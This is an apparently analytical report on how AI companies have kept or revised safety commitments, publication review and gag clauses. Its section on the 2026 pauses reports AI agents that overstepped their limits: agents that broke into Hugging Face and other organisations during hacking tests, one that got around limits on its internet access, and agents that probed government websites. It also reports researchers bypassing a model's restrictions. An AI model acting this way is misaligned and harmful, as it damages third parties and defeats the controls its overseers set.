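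OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. These people said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

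The missing 20% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten months into a four-year promise, an even schedule would have delivered only about 4% of the computing power secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which schedule applied. The promise could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because the team was asking for chips it could use at once and was still far below any reading of 20% a year.

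The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Office politics may explain part of the shortage. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, so the team lost the person best placed to argue for its budget. Five of the sources said the problems grew worse after that. Another said they had existed from the start, in which case the boardroom dispute can't be the whole explanation. Kahn does not report whether the chips went to customers, the next model or other research, so commerce is a likely but unproven cause.

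Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also disagreed with Leike about method. In their reply to him, they argued for close testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for moving the team's roughly 25 researchers into the wider research organisation, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence over it, but they may also find it harder to spend months on a question that doesn't help with the next release.

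Five senators later asked OpenAI about the promise in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*. If the company planned to keep it, they wanted a description of its steps towards the 20%, and they asked for the actual percentage only if it didn't. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). This answer let OpenAI avoid giving the percentage.

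Altman then restated the pledge in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). "As we said last July", he wrote, OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This differed from the original pledge, which covered only computing power secured by July 2023. The new version had no such limit, so it could require much more computing power as the company grew. But it also allowed OpenAI to count work on existing products, which the original had treated as extra. The company could therefore meet the new pledge without giving any computing power to the problem that the original was about.

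### Why the share spent on safety is hard to measure

The percentage of computing power devoted to safety means little unless the company defines safety work. For example, training on human preferences, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers, also makes the product more pleasant to use.

Suppose a developer spends 2% of its computing power on interpretability and ways of controlling untrustworthy models, 6% on testing models before release, and 15% on preference training. It could honestly report that 2%, 8% or 23% goes to safety, depending on which of these it counts. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety.

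Counting staff raises the same difficulty. An engineer who builds a filter against dangerous requests is doing safety work, but the filter may also be a condition of selling the product. A better measure would be how often managers refuse computing power to safety teams compared with product teams, which would show which work they give up when there isn't enough for both. The public knows something about OpenAI's refusals in 2023 and 2024 only because people close to the team spoke to a reporter, and most of them feared for their jobs or shares.

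### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's clearest promise concerned its models rather than its chips. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks introduced in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the company's safety procedures.

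Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The strictest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
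| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, when keeping a promise to pause would hurt a company most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. A company has that freedom without a policy, and the old text mattered because it limited Anthropic's choice about whether to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

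Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on the whole industry. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

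Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It also feared that the strictest safeguards might be "outright impossible" for one company. For example, it cited the research organisation RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to ensure it complied, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

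A developer that cared only about safety could make the same argument about competitors, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic put revenue first. The timing is more informative, because Anthropic gave up the promise before reaching the levels where it expected the costs of safeguards to be much higher. In May 2025, it had put in place the stricter safeguards that the policy required against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, at what it called "reasonable costs". Two weeks before the rewrite, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of the policy's thresholds.

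Anthropic made a similar but smaller change in the same month that it activated the stricter safeguards. It amended a footnote so that the safeguards no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have sensibly corrected an unrealistic standard, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

Some critics regard the rewrite as a broken promise. A writer from Anthropic, defending the change in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but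 "doesn't seem wrong". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change openly.

The old promise gave managers a commercial reason to fund safety research. If a model can't go on sale until it has a reliable filter against questions about weapons, the researchers building the filter are helping to launch the product. Anthropic says the policy worked this way and led it to develop better filters. The new version relies more on a published list of safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. The company acknowledges that work on them can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". By April, it had met two of the goals, one for launching ambitious security projects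 and the other for an internal report on data retention.

In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on its models' risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. It may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to meet "contractual obligations with third parties", so a cloud partner's confidentiality clause could keep a finding out of the public version. The policy offers some protection against this, since a designated officer must review major contracts for consistency with it and any outside reviewer sees a far less redacted report.

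### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of that rewrite, both companies had stopped some of their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

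OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

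OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

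| Decision | What the company gave up | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Two weeks of some training, and an earlier start to its largest run | The victim had already made the attack public |
| Anthropic's pause in August | Several weeks of riskier training and external hacking tests | Three organisations had been breached, and the press had covered it |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers | Product work by about 150 people | The need for better security, and customers who expect reliability |
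| OpenAI's pause in September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had probed government sites, and a senator had opened an inquiry |
| OpenAI's shelved release | Sales of GPT-6.1 Astra from October | Poor test results, after a summer of public incidents |

These decisions had costs that are hard to put in dollars. A developer still owes its suppliers during a pause, and OpenAI's commitments include $300 billion to the cloud company Oracle, according to *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*. But it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. The August pause also did not keep OpenAI's main product off the market for long, since GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September. The transfer of engineers probably left Anthropic with fewer new features, but reliability and privacy also help sell a product.

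The companies also had commercial reasons to act, since further break-ins could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits and regulation. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating both companies. So the pauses don't show what either company would have done if no victim had noticed.

The shelved release is the best evidence of restraint, because its immediate cause was an internal test result. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished model, but it did so after two months of public incidents, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. A year earlier, the same result might have led to a warning in the system card instead. The decision would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's ordinary priorities if it had come before the attack on Hugging Face.

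A pause can also reduce safety research. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and Anthropic stopped external tests of the abilities that had caused the trouble. Both companies had good reason, because the tests had become dangerous. But researchers learn how to contain an agent partly by running it, so a long pause could delay the safeguards a company needs before it can resume.

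### Publishing accounts of failures

Both companies published accounts of what their models had done, although these could help the victims sue. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. METR examined the agents' reasoning and how they had worked together, which an outsider can't do without the developer's records.

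OpenAI had less to gain from silence here than from silence about its measurements of copied text, which few outsiders knew about. Hugging Face had already told the public that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could have delayed the story but probably not prevented it.

Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain in this way, because the breaches had begun three months earlier and the public had not heard about them. The company may have decided that it owed the victims and the public an account. It may also have expected the story to come out after the attack on Hugging Face, and it may have wanted to settle the matter before offering shares to investors, who can sue over risks that a company conceals.

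The outside reports make it harder for a company to control how the incident is described, but the incident was already public. If the company reported an incident that only it had noticed, that would be better evidence that it publishes bad news regardless of the pressure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could learn about such incidents sooner if they worked inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

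This goes beyond Anthropic's February policy, which required an external review only if a risk report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. No model met that test at the time. In April, the company also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

An independent evaluator working inside a company could notice things that lawsuits and published reports usually don't reveal, such as a test that nobody ran or a request for chips that a manager refused. The evaluator's presence might also discourage such decisions, since a manager is less likely to cancel an awkward experiment if the evaluator will ask why.

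How much the public learns will depend on the evaluators' terms. A company that can dismiss its evaluators, or must approve what they publish, could keep the worst findings private. Anthropic's existing rules for external reviewers are a reasonable model. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and they can publish criticism without its approval as long as they don't reveal confidential information. That exception could be wide, because Anthropic counts proprietary details as confidential, and most facts about a training run are proprietary.

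Anthropic may also withhold material from its reviewers if sharing it would endanger legal privilege, the company's right to keep that material confidential, although it expects to do this rarely. Lawyers are most likely to raise this objection to documents about a pending lawsuit. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, so evaluators with the same remit could work inside a developer for years without checking how often its model reproduces novels or patients' records.

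## What researchers and directors say about publication review

In publication review, a researcher typically submits a draft to managers and, depending on the subject, to lawyers, security specialists and press officers. These reviewers can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it or reject it. Most of what the public knows about companies' decisions not to publish comes from people who worked at those companies.

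Most people who have spoken about review blame competition or the company's concern for its image. Only one account gives a specific legal proceeding as the company's reason for objecting to a paper. The company had no chance to block that paper because one of its outside directors had co-written it at a university.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

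The best-known rule was DeepMind's embargo on material it considered strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month embargo, while ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* treats six months as the minimum and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* treats it as the maximum. It is unclear how DeepMind decides which papers are strategic, and whether safety papers often qualify.

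Google had reason to be cautious about publishing. In 2017, its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," one current researcher told the Financial Times.

Delaying a paper on faster training by six months mainly slows other researchers down somewhat. A delay matters more if the paper describes a flaw in a product people are using. Developers replace their models so often that the paper may come out after most customers have moved to a newer version, and readers can't easily tell whether that version has the same flaw.

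DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers and contributes to the main conferences. ZDNet Korea reports that the newspaper's sources said publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible. Both statements could be roughly true, because DeepMind also works on biology, weather and mathematics, where a paper would reveal little about its chatbot. But "practically impossible" is probably an exaggeration, since Google published technical reports on its Gemini and Gemma models in the same period.

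Some scientists left over the restrictions. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". If the people who care most about publishing leave and those who stay stop proposing papers they expect reviewers to reject, refusals will fall even though the rules haven't changed, and a company could truthfully report that it blocks very few papers.

### Papers that embarrass the company or a competitor

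Fear of competitors explains the embargo, but not everything the scientists described. DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ZDNet Korea mentions a paper that found Gemini weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Competitors could learn most of what such a comparison shows by testing Gemini themselves, so DeepMind was more likely worried about what customers would think.

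DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like a hostile act against OpenAI. Although bad news about ChatGPT should help Google, OpenAI's researchers could respond by looking for flaws in Gemini. If developers avoid embarrassing each other, all their customers learn less, and the people best equipped to find flaws leave the job to universities with fewer resources.

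DeepMind answered that it does publish papers on security weaknesses, after giving the affected company a chance to fix them. For example, Carlini and others got ChatGPT to output its training data. They notified OpenAI roughly 90 days before publishing the study in November 2023, when some of them worked at DeepMind. So DeepMind did not ban all such papers at that time. This example doesn't show what happened to the paper in the Financial Times report, which reviewers may have judged on other grounds.

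Carlini left DeepMind in March 2025 because of how its leadership handled publication. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he says that getting approval to publish had become considerably harder over several years. He says he published regularly only because of "my willingness to just force my way through ...". His papers are therefore poor evidence that the system was open. A less established researcher with the same findings might have given up, and counts of published papers would not reveal this.

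Carlini wanted DeepMind to accept that research on security flaws should be open by default, because no single company can solve these problems, and that scientific papers should report what is true, without the gloss of a press release or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". That last phrase suggests that reviewers wanted changes in wording as well as delays. But he doesn't say that lawyers asked for them, and he deliberately kept the details private. He is known for memorization research, but that isn't enough to conclude that copyright was the problem. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and blamed only the leadership.

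Carlini joined Anthropic after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff. They told him that the company keeps its methods for building models and products private but treats safety as research to share. He wrote this before he had tried to publish anything there, and he acknowledged that others might not get the assurances he received. He planned to stay for a year. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison relayed a report that still placed Carlini at Anthropic, which is weak evidence that the arrangement suited him.

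### OpenAI's policy and economic research

Miles Brundage made a milder complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently advising executives and directors on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the topics he cared about.

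He also wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, and that he had helped draft several versions of OpenAI's rules. Business Insider reported that he "referenced disagreements" with OpenAI about what he could publish. He wrote that he had not always agreed with the company's position on review. He named no blocked paper, and he recommended OpenAI as a place to work. OpenAI did not answer Business Insider's request for comment. He wrote in his announcement, quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, that OpenAI had offered to support his work outside the company.

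Brundage gave bias as a separate reason for leaving. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but thought he had probably not fully succeeded, because he worked with its people every day. Outsiders also discounted what he said because of the industry's financial interests. If he is right, a company can distort research even when reviewers approve every paper, because researchers may soften their conclusions without noticing.

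Fortune (2024) reported Brundage's departure from OpenAI alongside allegations by another former researcher there, Suchir Balaji, that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. Brundage's account does not connect the two. He researched regulation, forecasting and the effects of AI on society, and he thought the case for working outside a company was stronger for policy research than for technical safety research.

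When he left, OpenAI's economic research team moved from his group to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In December 2025, Wired cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm that AI might do. It said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

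Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI also releases AI, it should build solutions as well as publish on the problems. A spokesperson said that the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits. Kwon's position sounds responsible, but it could justify holding back a finding until the company has something reassuring to publish with it, which might take a long time if the finding is about lost jobs.

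Job losses fall outside safety research in the narrow sense, although they are a harm caused by use of the product. The pressure here is reputational and political, because a study that predicts unemployment may encourage legislators to regulate or tax the company. The economists did publish some substantial work, including a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which Chatterji, Cunningham and others released in September 2025. Its subject was far less awkward than unemployment, so it doesn't show whether reviewers treated favourable and unfavourable results alike.

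### A director's paper during a federal inquiry

The clearest reference to legal risk comes from a 2023 dispute on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, a director and a researcher at Georgetown University, had co-written "Decoding Intentions", a paper published that October. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype that followed ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that the launch may have set off, and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its Claude chatbot.

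Altman objected to the paper in an email that the New York Times saw, saying it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Altman feared regulators would take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems (*OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions*, 2023).

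The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI was broader than the data breach investigation Al-Sibai describes. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information through its chatbot. It sent the company a 20-page letter with questions about its products, privacy safeguards and data security. The inquiry therefore partly concerned how OpenAI collected its training data, which copyright owners were also starting to challenge in court.

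Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. Several people told Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to other directors, for example by telling some that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner gone. OpenAI's spokesperson said this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". Toner later said publicly that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. They fired him in November, and Toner gave up her seat when he returned.

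Altman had some grounds for concern. Directors owe duties to the organisation they oversee, and a lawyer would normally want them to be careful in public during an investigation. Toner answered that she had written an academic analysis. Her paper also drew on public information, so it contained nothing about OpenAI that FTC officials couldn't already have read.

The episode is good evidence that a chief executive judged safety criticism by its effect on a legal inquiry, because it includes his own written words. It is weaker evidence about publication review, because Toner was not an employee, the paper contained no research from inside OpenAI, and Altman complained only after it was published. Still, a staff researcher who heard about the dispute might have decided to write about something else.

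### A weakness in a partner's model

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, gave the most direct on-the-record account of company lawyers telling someone to withdraw a public warning. In late 2023, he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. On 14 December, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until the company fixed the problem.

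Jones says Microsoft's legal department then demanded that he delete the letter. He deleted it, and in January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State that the lawyers had never given him the reason they promised. OpenAI said it had investigated his report immediately and that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the same about its own products, and added that it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public.

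In March, Jones complained to the FTC that Microsoft's image tool produced violent and sexual pictures from harmless prompts. CNBC repeated some of his tests and also got pictures of Disney characters, so the tool had a copyright problem. Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days. That supports his complaint about the product but doesn't show whether the original technique worked.

No public document gives the lawyers' reason. They may have wanted to protect OpenAI, since Microsoft was its largest backer, but they might equally have worried about Microsoft's own liability or about an employee publicising a security flaw before anyone had fixed it. Jones's letter was a warning, not a scientific paper, so it didn't go through publication review.

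A partner can also expose a weakness in a developer's model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Officials acted after talking to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose researchers said they had bypassed some of Fable 5's restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sherwood News. Anthropic played down the weakness and said other companies' models could have it too.

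Amazon's investment evidently did not keep its researchers' finding secret, but Amazon also sells competing models, and its motive is unclear. The incident may still make developers more cautious about their own research. If a report of one weakness has led to a new model being withdrawn within days, a company's reviewers have a strong reason to read a draft about another weakness very carefully.

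### Agreements not to criticise the company

Review covers what employees publish while they work at a company. A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, can stop them from describing the review after they leave.

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign such an agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, confirmed he had signed one about a year earlier, solely to keep his equity. The agreement also forbade him to disclose that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, said he had given up his equity so he could speak freely.

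Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the provision should never have been in its documents. He wrote that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back, though he could have signed them without reading those passages closely. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

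Until then, the public couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the agreement. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk. The next month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

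At Google DeepMind, the issue came up only in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures and that he had formally raised this in September without result.

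Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Two current employees told The Washington Post that the clause made it harder for them to warn the public about AI. "Often this is the only way that people find out about the harms," one said, as quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who had left. It also said it had removed the post-employment restriction for new employees and had always encouraged open discussion of safety. It has not said it will amend existing contracts.

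An unenforced clause can still keep people quiet. A researcher who talks to a reporter has to trust that a future manager will keep the promise not to enforce it, and she has little to gain personally from talking. But neither Liguori nor Kirsch resigned over a blocked safety paper, and the clause restricted criticism of Google on any subject.

### How far to trust people who leave

Researchers who leave a company and publicly explain why are likely to be unhappier than those who stay, and well known enough to find another job, as Carlini said of himself, so they are not a random sample of the company's researchers. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) cautions that an employee who criticises a company is not automatically impartial, and may misjudge the risk, not know all the facts, or dislike a lawful decision.

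Those who stay have biases too. Employees often hold shares, and a safety researcher whose savings depend on the next model has a financial reason not to conclude that the model needs another three months. Employees also seem afraid to speak. Bloomberg reported that in 2023 OpenAI employees were wary of approaching even the company's own directors, in case Altman found out.

Some researchers give almost no detail when they resign publicly. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Anthropic did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication. Sharma's remark could refer to commercial pressure on research, but also to long hours, office disagreements or doubts about the whole enterprise. Another safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left Anthropic at about the same time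 to become head of preparedness at OpenAI, according to VKTR.

The DeepMind evidence is stronger because several people described similar restrictions and Carlini gave a similar account under his own name. But he may have been one of the seven scientists who spoke to the Financial Times, so the two accounts may not be independent. Many other articles repeated the newspaper's story but added no new witnesses.

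There also seems to be no public staff survey of how often reviewers delay, change or refuse papers, so outsiders cannot tell whether what the seven scientists described happens to one paper in ten or one in a thousand. A company could publish how many drafts it refused each year, and why, without revealing any secrets.

Companies also have good reason to review papers before publication. A colleague may catch a mistake in the statistics, and a security specialist may notice that an example contains a real person's phone number or a method for attacking an unpatched product.

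What reviewers remove is a clue to their motive, because danger is a better reason for cutting a method than for cutting a result. The review of the paper comparing Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4 looks commercial, because it is hard to see how a lower score could endanger anyone. The motive for blocking the ChatGPT paper is less clear. Carlini and Brundage gave too little detail for this test to work.

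The accounts provide stronger evidence that competition and reputation affect publication review than that lawsuits do. This may be partly because people are less free to discuss legal advice. A scientist can tell a reporter that her manager worried about competitors, but a lawyer's objection to her paper is probably privileged, and she could get into legal trouble for repeating it. The researchers who told The Atlantic that lawyers had interfered with memorization research would not discuss their cases on the record. Legal pressure could therefore be more common than these accounts suggest, but the lack of testimony doesn't prove that it is.

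### What whistleblower laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has given some of these people legal protection since it took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or to use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting. The protection covers employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors.

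She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act, for instance by making a false statement about such a risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

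The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on them, but not reports to newspapers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues need only show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

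Most disputes over publication fall outside these terms:

| What the employee does | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A risk researcher tells the attorney general that the company misstated the result of a biological weapons test | Probably |
| The same researcher tells a newspaper | No |
| An economist complains that reviewers blocked a paper on job losses | No, because job losses are not a catastrophic risk under the act |
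| An engineer reports that an image generator produces violent pictures | No, for the same reason |
| A researcher reports that a model recites novels or patients' records | No, unless the company has also violated the act |

An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, which could include copyright infringement, to a government agency or a manager. But a company is generally free to decide which research it publishes, so a researcher whose paper is refused usually has no violation to report.

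DeepMind's London staff depend mainly on British law. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety when the worker reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. The lifetime clause that Kirsch published therefore can't lawfully stop him from making such a report. It might still apply if he said only that Google had published too little about Gemini's weaknesses.

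## What medicine, social media and aviation suggest

Accounts from AI researchers can't establish how often commercial pressure changes what companies publish. The effect is easier to measure in medicine, because companies and public bodies run similar trials and usually declare who paid. Lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have exposed how its lawyers treated research on harm to users. Airlines and hospitals have spent decades trying to collect reports of mistakes without deterring people from reporting them.

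### Who pays for a drug trial

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| What favoured the sponsor's product | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
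|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if, for example, half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the industry studies would too. The result on harm is too uncertain to show whether the two groups differ.

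Poor methods don't explain the gap. Industry studies were about as likely as others to assign patients to treatments properly, follow them up and report the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

A careful trial can still favour its sponsor. The reviewers thought this could happen through, among other things, how a company frames the question, designs the study and words the conclusion (Medical Xpress, 2017). For instance, a company might compare its drug with too small a dose of a competitor's. Every measurement would be accurate, but doctors would learn little about which drug to prescribe. An AI developer could similarly test its safeguards only against weak attacks, and an auditor who checked only the statistics would find nothing wrong.

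Part of the gap may not come from bias, because companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, and those trials should succeed more often. The reviewers still concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, which is a strong conclusion to draw from trials that were not randomly assigned to sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* later found a similar pattern, with results favouring the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

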